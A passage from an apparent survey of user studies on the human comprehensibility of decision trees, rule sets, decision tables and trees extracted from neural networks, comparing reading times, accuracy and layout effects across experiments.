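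The way a tree was presented could matter as much as its size. Respondents preferred a graphical tree to the same tree in plain text by an average of 2.31, more than they preferred 4 leaves to 10. They preferred meaningful attribute names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Each figure comes from a single pair of trees, but together they suggest that how the software draws a tree could easily matter more than a modest difference in leaf counts between two extraction methods.

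### Rule sets about aliens

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem of prior knowledge by using an invented subject. They told participants that a machine learning system had learned which foods each alien in a group liked in which situations. In a second version, the system had learned which medicines to give for which symptoms. The two versions had the same logical structure, and every question concerned a different alien. The researchers wrote the rule sets by hand.

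For each question, the participant saw a rule set, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation was consistent with the rules. The researchers call this verification. They varied four things:

- The rule set had 2, 6 or 10 lines.
- The outcome of each line had 2 or 5 terms. "Vegetables and candy or spices", for instance, has three.
- The rule set used between one and five new concepts. One line might define an alien as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing, and a later line would give the foods for a windy alien. In half the questions the concept had a name like this, and in the other half the rules spelled out "checking the news or coughing" wherever they needed it.
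- The facts about the alien appeared between one and five times in the rules.

The team recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and analysed data from the 452 who did well enough on practice questions.

A year later, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) published an extended version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. It added a forward simulation task, in which participants made the recommendation themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367. The sizes were similar to those in the earlier version, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and one, three or five new concepts.

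Both teams used regression to estimate how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly. The ranges below cover the recipe and medicine versions.

| Change to the rule set | 2018 experiments | 2019 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 s | 1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One more term per outcome | 1.3 to 1.7 s | 1.6 to 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 s | 5.9 to 6.0 s |
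| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 11.8 to 15.3 s | 7.9 to 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the alien's facts | 2.1 to 2.4 s | 0.9 to 1.9 s |

New concepts slowed people significantly in all four cases, as did giving those concepts names. Extra lines did so in both versions of the 2018 experiment but only one version in 2019. Longer outcomes had a significant effect only in one version in 2019, and repetition only in one version in 2018. (The 2019 text names the recipe version as the one where lines and terms mattered, but the p-values in its table point to the medicine version. Other results in the paper show the same reversal, so either the text or the table has probably swapped the two.)

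Accuracy followed a different pattern. Narayanan and colleagues found that it fell as lines were added, and the drop was significant in the medicine version. In that version, though, people were significantly more accurate when there were more new concepts. The researchers suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully. Lage and colleagues found that no kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy.

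In the 2019 experiments, errors depended on the task instead. In the experiment on size, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of those for forward simulation (predicting the model's output) in one version and less than a fifth in the other. Counterfactual questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. This matters for a lender whose applicants want to know what to change, because testing only forward simulation would make the rules look easier to use than they are.

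The weak effects on accuracy are partly due to the study design. Both teams told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed and set no time limit. Their pilot studies showed much lower accuracy under time pressure. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, who made up a quarter of the recruits in 2018 and 59% in 2019. The results therefore describe people who can already follow rules and are in no hurry. Someone working under time pressure, such as a clerk with a queue of applicants, might make mistakes on models that only slowed these participants down.

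### Why new concepts cost more than extra lines

Lage and colleagues conclude that developers should pay most attention to new concepts, then to the size of the rule set, and least to repeated terms. They point out that developers had worked to reduce overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, the factor that affected readers least.

The ranking is hard to interpret because lines, concepts and repetitions are different units, and the size of each effect depends on the range tested. Going from 2 to 10 lines added around 9 seconds in 2019, and going from one concept to five added around 24. A developer who could remove either one concept or ten lines would probably save readers more time by removing the lines.

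The design of the experiments also made concepts harder to skip than lines. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) write in their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, that they made every concept necessary for the answer, so each new concept added a step to the reader's work. An extra line often didn't. In the experiment on size, every fact about the alien appeared three times however long the rule set was, and the interface highlighted conditions in blue, so people could skim past much of the added text. This may also be why an extra line had a smaller effect than in 2018, although the 2019 figures average over three tasks instead of one.

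On this reading, the experiments agree with the survey of trees. Extra steps needed to reach an answer slow readers down more than extra material in the model that they can ignore.

Both teams expected that naming a concept would save time, but people were faster when the rules spelled the concept out. With a name, the reader has to find two lines instead of one. The names were also arbitrary, since "windy" has no obvious link to coughing. Lage and colleagues cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster when people recognised them. They propose testing whether familiarity or frequent reuse would change their own result.

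Counting conditions can favour the version of a rule set that takes longer to read. Suppose three lending rules each require a home and a guarantor. Written out in full, these requirements take six conditions. If one line defines such applicants as "secured" and each rule uses that term, the total falls to five, two in the definition and one in each rule. But the evidence from the alien experiments suggests that readers may well take longer with the second version.

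### Evidence on very large trees

Almost everyone assumes that people can't understand a very large tree. Narayanan and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine anyone finding a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable, on any reasonable definition, as one with five. Lage and colleagues make the same point about rule sets with 5,000 rules and five. Both arguments appeal to common sense, and neither team tested a tree or a rule set longer than ten lines.

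The trees that researchers have tested on people are also small. The animal trees had at most 11 leaves and 20 nodes. The largest trees in the study by Confalonieri and colleagues had between 21 and 30 questions, so they had at most 31 leaves if every question has two answers. No published experiment appears to have tested readers on a tree with more than about 50 leaves.

*What makes classification trees comprehensible* says its researchers limited tree size to keep the text on the screen readable, and argues that people rarely use large trees anyway. It also warns against generalising the results to larger trees. Within the tested range, larger models were fairly consistently harder to understand. An earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, as Piltaver and colleagues summarise it, also found that people were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. But a trend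 across trees with 3 to 11 leaves can't show whether difficulty keeps rising steadily, levels off or suddenly becomes overwhelming in larger trees.

Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, quotes Quinlan's (1991) account of a case that Michie had described in 1986. A learning algorithm had produced a tree for a chess endgame from a complete set of positions. The tree was entirely correct, but chess experts couldn't understand it at all. Michie called the result "just a total blackout". This is expert testimony, with no tasks, response times or smaller tree for comparison, so it can't show whether the tree's size or the attributes it used made it hard to understand.

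In his thesis, Shapiro tried to solve this problem with a method he called structured induction. Chess experts split an endgame into smaller problems, and the algorithm learned a separate tree for each. Gaines describes the solution as nine trees with 122 nodes in total, with each tree using four to seven attributes. Shapiro presented the resulting rules as understandable to people, but Gaines found the nine trees fairly difficult to understand separately and incomprehensible when combined. Neither judgment comes from a controlled test with readers.

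Shapiro's method relies on named concepts, which slowed people down in the alien experiments. But chess players already use his concepts, such as the threat of a delayed skewer (an attack on one piece that exposes another behind it). A name for something the reader already knows may be worth the extra line. The alien experiments didn't test this, since their designers deliberately excluded prior knowledge.

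### Limits that researchers infer

Some researchers use a limit from psychology because they lack experiments on large trees. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares trees limited to a depth of 4 with trees allowed to reach a depth of 20. It criticises the deeper trees partly because their explanations far exceed a threshold of five to nine, which it cites from Feldman (2000) as a suggested limit of human understanding.

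That threshold is a doubtful guide to reading trees. Lage and colleagues mention Miller's (1956) very similar estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But someone following a path through a tree on a page doesn't have to remember all the earlier answers, because their position in the tree shows what they were. In the animal survey, the questions went as deep as seven, and "classify" answers were 97.6% correct overall.

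Memory does matter when readers have to use a model without seeing it. *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) includes a user study in which people sorted records into categories using patterns from a decision tree of depth seven. Each of the tree's ten leaves for the category of interest gave one pattern. People did well when they could see the patterns but much worse when they had to recall them. Limiting length therefore makes more sense for rules that a doctor has to memorize than for a tree displayed on a clinic wall.

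Other researchers keep the tree small and assume people will understand it. *Comprehensive decision tree models in bioinformatics* describes a method that tunes trees to fit within preset visual boundaries and concludes that the simple trees are easy to understand. Its user study measured how long people took to tune a tree, not how well they understood it.

Current work often stays within the range of model sizes that researchers have tested, though not always to make the models easier to read. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) uses trees to divide people into groups and summarise what each group could change to get a better outcome. The default depth is three, so practitioners see at most eight groups. Computation time is one reason for this limit. On one dataset, increasing the depth from three to four made the search almost 13 times slower, at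 about 4.4 hours.

### Following one path and understanding the whole tree

The common-sense claim about 5,000 nodes is much more convincing for some tasks than for others. In a balanced tree of yes-or-no questions, where every path has the same length, each extra level doubles the number of leaves but adds only one question to the path for any single case.

To check a general statement, such as the one about home owners with a guarantor, the reader has to look at every leaf that such an applicant could reach. If every path in the balanced tree tests for both home ownership and a guarantor, those two answers rule out three quarters of the leaves, and the reader has to check the rest.

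| Depth of balanced tree | Leaves | Questions for one case | Leaves to check for the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 128 | 7 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 256 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12 | 1,024 |

A tree with about 5,000 nodes has about 2,500 leaves. If it is balanced, a prediction takes 11 or 12 questions, only about ten more than in a tree with five nodes. Checking the statement about home owners would mean reading around 625 leaves. Reading the whole tree at ten seconds a leaf would take nearly seven hours, and the reader would then have to remember enough of it to describe what the model does. People could probably still use the tree to classify a case, but they would be very unlikely to understand it as a whole.

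The limited survey results fit this arithmetic. Extra leaves made little difference to questions that people could answer near the top of the tree and mattered most in "discover", where people had to scan most or all of the tree. The 11-leaf trees were far too small to show how wide the gap could become.

The shape of the tree also matters. In the most lopsided tree, every question has a leaf on one side and the rest of the tree on the other. With 2,500 leaves, the longest path has 2,499 questions, and the average path has about 1,250 if cases are spread evenly over the leaves. The size of such a tree therefore also affects how many questions a reader must follow for a single prediction, unless most cases reach a leaf near the top. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* recommends giving the most common and most important cases short paths.

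Size is a bigger problem for rule sets than for trees. One answer at the top of a tree can rule out half the model, but someone looking for a matching rule may have to glance at every line. At the lowest rate in the alien experiments, about one second a line, checking 5,000 rules would take well over an hour for a single case. This is a rough illustration at best, because it extrapolates from ten lines to 5,000.

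The number of questions on a path through a tree is only a minimum estimate of the reader's work. A tree with thousands of nodes won't fit on one page or screen, so the reader has to find the next question as well as answer it. An interactive display could remove most of the searching by showing one question at a time, but it would also hide the rest of the model. Nobody seems to have measured how either way of displaying such a large tree affects people's answers.

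## Experiments that compare tables, trees, rules and page layouts

An analyst who has extracted a model can usually present it as a table, a tree or a set of rules without changing any of its outputs. The lending rule, for example, has a fidelity of 100% in all three formats. If people read one format faster or with fewer mistakes, choosing it makes the model easier to understand without lowering its fidelity, whereas pruning a tree usually lowers fidelity. Researchers have compared formats in experiments since at least 1986, but their results conflict on whether tables or trees are better.

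### An experiment that favoured tables

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. The participants were business students who had not used any of these formats before.

The students classified cases, checked whether statements about a model were true, and judged whether two models were equivalent, meaning that both give the same outcome for every possible case. Judging equivalence can be hard even with small models. Someone comparing the seven-leaf and eight-leaf versions of the lending tree may well not notice that they always give the same outcome.

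Students were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats. In a vote after the test, they also clearly preferred tables for ease of use. The result is more convincing because students were both faster and more accurate, whereas hasty readers would have made more mistakes. But a statistically significant difference can still be small, so a lender can't work out from the ranking how many mistakes a table would prevent.

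Accuracy and confidence dropped with larger models. Piltaver and colleagues also report that logical questions, such as checking a statement, were considerably harder than classifying a case. In their own later animal survey, accuracy on these two tasks was almost equal. People may know enough about animals to check many statements without the tree, but that knowledge would not help them with an unfamiliar model.

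The tables may have succeeded because a table keeps each attribute in a fixed place. To check whether every home owner with a guarantor gets a loan, a reader of the lending table scans two rows and finds three columns that could apply. In the tree, the reader has to trace different branches to find the three leaves to check.

### Experiments that favoured trees

Two earlier experiments, summarised in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021), had reached the opposite conclusion. Subramanian and colleagues (1992) tested how well people could follow investment strategies presented as a table or a tree, and found that trees were better for interpreting conditional logic. The other experiment, apparently Vessey and Weber (1986), compared trees and tables with structured text, which uses if-then-else statements. Structured text did better than either when people had to identify the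 conditions that lead to a given action.

The Slovene study *Razumljivost baz znanja kot dejavnik učinkovitosti ekspertnih sistemov za podporo odločanju* (Vizjak Pavšič, Musek and Rajkovič, 1995) tested formats from DEX, a program that helps experts write down the rules behind a complex decision. DEX can display the same rules as a table, a tree or a three-dimensional graph, or summarise them as percentage weights that show how much each attribute matters.

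The 266 participants were between 17 and 30 years old: 102 were in their last year of secondary school, 108 were studying computing or mathematics, and 56 were studying education or social work. Each person saw only one format and answered multiple-choice questions about ten sets of rules. The rules covered five topics, including buying a car, judging children's talent for sport and allocating housing loans. Each topic had a simpler set with two attributes and five questions, and a more complex set with three attributes and ten questions.

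The researchers calculated a comprehension index:

I = (P − N) / (P + N)

P is the number of right answers and N is the number of wrong ones. The index is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are wrong. Participants also rated their format on seven-point scales, where higher is better.

| Format | Participants | Index | Share of right answers implied by the index | Rated understandability | Rated clarity of layout |
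|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 73 | 0.55 | 78% | 5.56 | 5.09 |
| Tables | 65 | 0.32 | 66% | 4.74 | 3.79 |
| Three-dimensional graphs | 68 | 0.26 | 63% | 4.22 | 3.63 |
| Weights | 60 | −0.07 | 47% | 4.18 | 4.02 |

The weights contain much less information than the other formats, which explains much of their low score. Trees and tables contain the same information, so the gap of about 12 percentage points between them is better evidence of the effect of format. People who scored higher also tended to rate their format as more understandable, with an overall correlation of 0.57. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between formats, since trees came first on both measures.

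Trees were the only format whose scores did not drop substantially for the more complex rules. The researchers defined complexity as the number of attributes multiplied by the number of options, which ranged from 6 to 15. Scores for tables fell almost linearly as complexity rose. The researchers attribute the difference to how people search, since readers go directly from the top of a tree to the correct leaf but may have to look through a whole table. This is consistent with the animal survey, in which extra leaves made little difference when the answer was near the top of the tree.

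The subject of the rules also mattered much more for tables than for trees. Tables scored lowest on the complex rules for housing loans, which most participants found unfamiliar and which had similar labels ("priority", "more priority" and "most priority"). With familiar subjects and distinct labels, complex tables were nearly as easy to read as simple ones.

Two features of the study make the advantage of trees less certain. The main significance test covered all four formats together, including the weights, so it does not establish that trees beat tables. Participants also had a time limit of about 45 minutes for 75 questions, or 36 seconds per question before allowing for any instructions. The researchers observed that people with tables worked relatively slowly and that some participants rushed or left out the last subject, so the index reflects speed as well as accuracy.

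### Why the results conflict

The best format could depend on the task. Huysmans and colleagues tested this idea, known as cognitive fit, but Piltaver and colleagues report that it received only limited support. Structured text worked well for finding the conditions for an action, which suggests that the task can sometimes change the ranking. But there is little evidence that differences in task explain why tables did best in the 2011 study and not in the 1995 one.

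Differences in training don't explain the conflict well either. In the DEX study, mathematics students did best, followed by computing students and then school pupils, so training helped people read rules in general. But it could only explain the conflict if some groups read tables better than trees and others the reverse. The clearest difference of that kind involved the three-dimensional graphs, which gave people from the social sciences much more trouble than they gave scientists. Familiarity could still have played some part, since business students have probably read far more tables than trees.

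The type of table is a more promising explanation. Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues print an example that rates a product's position in the market:

| Row | Price competitiveness | Quality | Market position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above average | average or better | above average |
| 2 | average or better | above average | above average |
| 3 | average | average | average |
| 4 | below average | any | below average |
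| 5 | any | below average | below average |

Some products match more than one row of this table, so it isn't single-hit. A product that is above average on both attributes matches rows 1 and 2, and one that is below average on both matches rows 4 and 5. The table is a rule set arranged in rows, and readers can't use one attribute to narrow down the rows as cleanly as they can in a tree. A single-hit version would need six columns, as many as an equivalent tree has leaves. Four of the five researchers who ran the 2011 experiment had previously worked with Mues and colleagues on tables for credit scoring, so they probably used single-hit tables like the one for the lending rule.

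If so, the two experiments may not conflict. Single-hit tables could be easier to read than trees, and trees easier than tables with overlapping rows. This remains a guess, because the experiments also differed in their readers, subjects and time limits. A direct test would show people the same function in all three forms. Without such a test, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that tables are easier to read than trees.

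### Rule sets and rule lists

A single rule in a rule list can be misleading when read alone, because it applies only if no earlier rule did. Suppose a list starts with "if there are unpaid debts, refuse" and continues with "else, if the applicant owns a home and has a guarantor, approve". The second rule applies only to applicants without unpaid debts, though it seems to cover every home owner with a guarantor. To read the tenth rule correctly, the reader has to keep in mind the conditions of the previous nine.

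Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) tested whether this makes lists harder to understand. Each of 47 students on a data-mining course at Stanford saw either a rule set or a rule list that diagnosed diseases from patients' records. The students wrote two short descriptions of the patients who would receive a particular diagnosis, and answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be certain of a diagnosis.

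| Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 s | 36 s |

Many of the mistakes came from the order of the list. Students described a rule as if it stood alone and forgot the exceptions created by the rules above it. Some also described one disease in terms of another, writing, for example, that a patient without lung cancer was likely to have depression.

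The gap in correct descriptions is very large, but the figures for time and length are less reliable because they include only correct descriptions. If about half the students saw the list, its figures come from only about eight correct descriptions out of around 47.

Besides rule order, the two models differed in that different algorithms had learned them and they computed different functions. The set had 12 rules and covered all six diseases, while the list had 11 rules and left out two of the diseases. Size alone is unlikely to explain the result, however. The researchers reported an average rule length of 3.17 conditions for the set and 8.46 for the list, but the figure for the list includes the conditions of all earlier rules. If the list's rules were all about the same length, each had about 1.4 conditions of its own. The whole list, which was harder to describe, would then have contained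 about 16 conditions, compared with 38 in the set.

The description task may also have given the rule set an unfair advantage. Some of its rules overlapped, so a patient could match rules for two diseases. Students could apparently earn full marks by restating every rule for a disease, without working out what happens to patients who also match a rule for another disease. Siala and colleagues showed that such conflicts can make a rule unreliable when read on its own. The comparison therefore gives the strongest evidence about rule sets with little or no conflict.

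Rule lists should be easier to use for predicting the outcome of one case than for describing a group of patients, because the reader can stop at the first rule that matches. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a test in which 66 undergraduates taking a machine learning course used models from five rule-learning methods to predict the outcomes for two cases. Accuracy was highest for MARS and BRS, which both produce rule sets, and lowest for SBRL, which produces rule lists.

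Order alone can't explain that result, because students did better with CBA, another method that produces lists, than with SBRL. Response times also reflected the size and style of the models. Students using MARS needed less than half as much time as those using CBA or Ripper, the fifth method. MARS favours small models and lets a single condition include several values, such as "lives in the north or the east", so the faster responses can't be attributed to the lack of order alone.

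### "At least m of n" and ordinary logic

M-of-n conditions keep models short. *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (2023) includes them because they resemble checklists, such as a list of symptoms that point to an illness. It measures a formula's complexity by counting its attributes and logical operators, so "at least two of the four favourable conditions hold" scores 5, one for each condition and one for the operator.

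The same rule is much longer in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a group of conditions joined by "and". The original lending rule is already in this form, with two alternatives of two conditions each. A DNF formula for "at least two of four" has to list all six pairs, which takes 12 conditions. Its complexity is 19, counting the 12 conditions, six "ands" and one "or".

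The shorter version is easier to read only if people find counting easier than checking the alternatives. Researchers tested this with tooth expressions, a more general type of condition. *On Knowledge Dependence in Weighted Description Logic* (Galliani, Kutz and colleagues, 2019) explains that tooth operators are used to say that something meets "enough" of a list of descriptions. Each description has a weight, and the expression is true if the weights of the descriptions that are met add up to at least a set threshold. An m-of-n condition is the special case in which every weight is 1 and the threshold is m.

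Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri (2022) gave people two classification tasks using tooth expressions and several types of disjunctive normal form (DNF) formula in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Tooth Expressions*. They recorded accuracy, response time, confidence and how understandable people found each format. People were generally faster with tooth expressions, and those less familiar with logic also found them more understandable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators* (2022) adds that the results depended on the task, the type of DNF formula and the respondents' background.

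These results give some support to Trepan's use of m-of-n conditions, at least for classifying cases. But replacing a DNF rule with a count can lower fidelity, as it does for the lending rule. An m-of-n condition makes a model easier to read without lowering fidelity only where the conditions have interchangeable effects on the network's output.

The results probably don't extend to every oblique rule either. *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning* (Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel, 2022) describes tests that combine many attributes as extremely hard to understand. This may be true of a rule that multiplies income, age and debt by different decimals, but tooth expressions show that weighted sums aren't always hard. Adding three small whole numbers is much simpler. The paper proposes a compromise in which a test can involve two attributes at once. The user sees the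 two attributes as parallel vertical axes, with a line for each case, and selects a rectangular region between them. Estivill-Castro and colleagues tested their system, which also helps people build trees, with more than 100 users and report that the results support it.

### What layout alone can change

The way rules appear on the page can affect readers even when the format and logic stay the same. In pilot studies for their alien experiments, Narayanan and colleagues varied the text colour and page arrangement. They also compared rules with narrative paragraphs, and "if A, then B" with "B if A". All of these affected response time and accuracy. The team then used the version with the highest accuracy and user satisfaction, so its main results come from people reading rules in a fairly good layout. Respondents in *What makes classification trees comprehensible* also had clear preferences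 about how a tree was drawn.

*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reports a controlled experiment on layout with 338 people recruited online. Everyone saw the same 18 rules, each with at most three conditions, which predicted the risk of a disease from eight attributes. In a pilot study, people had guessed answers from what they already knew about diabetes, so the researchers replaced attribute names such as "age" and "body mass index" with the names of minerals.

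One group saw the rules as ordinary lines of text. The other three groups saw them aligned, with a separate column for each attribute, such as calcium. The aligned rules showed the values as text, as coloured blocks whose position indicated low, medium or high, or as both.

Participants answered two types of question. In the first, they started from a value and had to find an outcome, such as the most common prediction among the rules that match a person with high calcium. In the second, they started from an outcome and had to find a value, such as the most common magnesium value among the rules that predict high risk. With ordinary text, both types took around 40 seconds on average.

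| Aligned layout | Time saved, from value to outcome | Time saved, from outcome to value | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 18.4 s | 7.4 s | +3 and 0 |
| Coloured blocks | 19.4 s | 11.5 s | +2 and −2 |
| Both | 18.6 s | 9.9 s | +2 and +1 |

Alignment nearly halved the time for the first type of question. Coloured blocks added less than a second to that saving, but about four seconds for the second type. Accuracy hardly changed, and for the first type it was already close to 100%, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers had expected people to be more confident with ordinary text because it was familiar, but confidence was slightly higher with aligned rules in most comparisons. (The effort ratings are hard to interpret. The paper describes 5 as low effort and reports lower scores for aligned rules, but concludes that these rules took less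 effort.)

A saving of 18 seconds is large compared with the effects of size in the alien experiments, where an extra line added between one and four seconds. The comparison is rough because the questions were different. Yuan and colleagues asked people to find and compare several matching rules, which columns should make easier. Someone who only needs the outcome for one complete case might save much less time. *Visualizing Rule Sets* defends the choice of questions on the grounds that people often have only a partial description in mind, as a doctor might when thinking about a typical patient.

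The experiment suggests another reason why tables did well in 2011. Aligning a rule set turns it into a kind of table, with a row for each rule and a column for each attribute. Some of the advantage of tables over rules may come from this alignment rather than from the single-hit logic, and an analyst could then get that part of the advantage by aligning the rules without converting them. Alignment isn't enough to beat a tree in every setting, though, because the DEX tables were also aligned and didn't beat the trees.

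More elaborate displays have less evidence behind them. *RuleMatrix* (2018) presents rules extracted from a classifier as an interactive matrix. Nine people aged 22 to 30 used it to explore a list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions. They completed 12 tasks in an average of 14 minutes and 43 seconds, about 74 seconds per task, and took longer when they had to search and compare several rules. One participant liked finding his own hypotheses among the rules and seeing how the model handled them. But nobody in the study used the same rules as plain text, so the times don't show whether the matrix made the rules easier to understand.

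## Experiments with trees extracted from neural networks

In most of the experiments above, researchers wrote the models by hand or learned them directly from data. An extracted tree may be harder to read than one of these models of the same size, because the algorithm picks the attributes and thresholds that best reproduce the network, whether or not they mean anything to a person. A reader can also follow the tree perfectly and still mispredict the network, because the two give different outputs in some cases.

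Two papers report in detail how well people used trees that copied a trained network. Confalonieri and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of extracting the tree. *Rules or Weights* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared trees with linear weights.

### How Trepan queries the network

Trepan uses only the network's outputs, never its weights. It builds a tree in these steps:

1. Run the training cases through the network and record its outputs, which replace the true answers.
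2. Pick the unfinished node where another question promises the largest improvement. At first, this is the top of the tree.
3. List the conditions a case must meet to reach that node, generate new cases that meet them, and record the network's output for each.
4. Calculate the information gain of each possible question, which is how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the network's output. Put the question with the highest gain into the tree.
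5. Create a new node for each answer. If nearly all the cases at a node get the same output, make it a leaf. Otherwise, add it to the unfinished nodes.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no unfinished nodes remain or the tree reaches a preset size.

Step 3 matters most deep in the tree. Suppose a lender has records of 400 applicants, but only six have a good income, unpaid debts and a home. Six cases are too few to choose the next question reliably. Trepan can generate several hundred more applicants of this kind and label each one with the network's decision.

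Because of step 2, Trepan adds the most useful questions first. If an analyst limits the tree to ten questions, it should contain roughly the ten that contribute most to fidelity, although Trepan chooses them one at a time and may miss a better combination.

### How Trepan Reloaded favours general concepts

Information gain takes no account of whether people are familiar with an attribute. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, changed step 4 to address this. Their algorithm uses an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. An ontology for lending might state, for example, that gender is a quality and that male and female are genders. The researchers expected people to find general concepts more familiar than specific ones, so they reduced the information gain of specific attributes:

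adjusted gain = information gain × log s / log N

N is the number of concepts in the ontology, and s is the number that fall under the attribute, including the attribute itself and an "empty" concept that logicians place under every other concept.

In a small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has only the empty concept under it, so s is 2 and the multiplier is 0.27. "Gender" also has male and female under it, so s is 4 and the multiplier is 0.54. An attribute as specific as "loan applicant" would therefore need twice the information gain of gender to be chosen over it.

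Attributes missing from the ontology get an adjusted gain of zero, so they can't appear in the tree. The ontology for the loan data had no concepts for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded used neither.

### Results from 63 readers

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network to predict heart disease and another to predict loan approvals. From each network, they used each of two algorithms to extract a small tree (up to 10 questions), a medium one (11 to 20) and a large one (21 to 30), making six trees per network. The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers; 28 had a doctorate, and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees. Each participant saw trees from only one of the networks and did not know which algorithm had produced which tree.

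Participants answered classification (forward simulation) and inspection questions about the trees. In the counterfactual task, they read about a person the tree had classified as ineligible, such as a man with three children, and said what the person could do to become eligible.

| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Mean time, Trepan | Mean time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
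| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Counterfactual | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

With Trepan Reloaded, errors fell by about half in the first two tasks and by about a third in the counterfactual task. But a third of the counterfactual answers were still wrong. A bank that gives refused applicants such a tree shouldn't assume that they can work out what to change.

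Classification times with the Trepan trees varied widely, with a standard deviation of 65 seconds, so a few very slow answers may have raised the average. People were still significantly faster with Trepan Reloaded when the researchers analysed the logarithm of the times, which reduces the influence of such answers. In the counterfactual task, the gain in accuracy was significant only for the loan trees. Inspection may look quicker than classification because participants had already seen the same six trees when classifying.

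Fidelity fell only slightly, from 89.25% to 88.17% on the heart data and from 92.75% to 92.64% on the loan data. Accuracy on the true outcomes fell further, by 3.2 and 1.6 percentage points, but that matters less when the tree is meant to describe the network.

### Why size doesn't explain the gain

The trees produced by Trepan Reloaded scored only slightly lower on syntactic complexity, which is based on leaves and branches, so smaller trees probably don't fully explain the result.

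The researchers also ran regressions that included both the complexity score and the algorithm, to estimate how people would do with the two kinds of tree if the scores were equal. More complex trees led to more errors and slower answers, and the slowdown was greater in the inspection task. Trepan Reloaded still had a significant advantage in accuracy, time, confidence and rated understandability after accounting for complexity. The researchers found no significant sign that its advantage in accuracy, time or ratings depended on complexity.

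The gain can remain after this adjustment because the score doesn't depend on what the questions are about. Replacing a question about self-employment with one about gender leaves the score unchanged, even if people find gender easier to think about. This is some of the best evidence that people can understand one extracted tree better than another of the same size.

The experiment is weaker evidence that general concepts caused the difference. It had 63 readers but only six pairs of trees, and the regressions allowed for differences between people but not between individual trees within each kind. If each pair counts as one observation, even a win for Trepan Reloaded in all six would happen by luck about 1.6% of the time. Trepan Reloaded also excluded some attributes completely, so general concepts were not the only difference between the trees. For example, one inspection statement was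 that education could affect the outcome for a woman, which a reader can reject at a glance if the tree never mentions education. To separate the two effects, researchers could give ordinary Trepan the same restricted list of attributes.

Favouring familiar attributes can also mislead the reader about the network. In the small loan tree from Trepan Reloaded, the first question is about gender, partly because the ontology classes gender as more general than being married or self-employed. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest extracted trees could help people find bias, and give gender as an example. But an auditor who assumes the first question is about the network's most important attribute could overestimate how much the network relies on gender. The auditor would also learn nothing about credit history, even if the network used it.

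### Trees and weights that copy the same network

Rawshan and colleagues tested people on two small networks, each with six input attributes. One predicted whether a mushroom was edible, and the other whether a wine was high quality. The researchers labelled the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants would rely less on what they already knew.

They copied each network twice, once as a decision tree with a depth of 2 or 3 and once as a linear model, shown as a list of weights. To use the weights, a person multiplies each attribute's value by its weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above zero. A third group of participants saw a mixture of trees and linear models.

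Each of the 340 participants made 40 predictions about the network's output. They could see the tree or weights in some of these trials and had to rely on memory in others. After each prediction, participants saw the network's actual output. They then did 40 counterfactual trials, in which they changed one attribute to try to change the network's output.

Confalonieri and colleagues scored answers against the tree, whereas Rawshan and colleagues scored them against the network and chose the cases so that each extracted tree agreed with the network on 90% of them. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would score 90%, and someone who guessed would score about 50%.

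The scores can be converted into a rough estimate of how often people followed the tree correctly. There are only two outputs, so a reader matches the network either by following the tree when it is right or by misreading it when it is wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the reader follows the tree, then:

score = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

| Data | Tree | Predictions that matched the network | Estimated share that followed the tree |
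|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | In view | 78.7% | 86% |
| Mushrooms | Hidden | 63.9% | 67% |
| Wine | In view | 74.8% | 81% |
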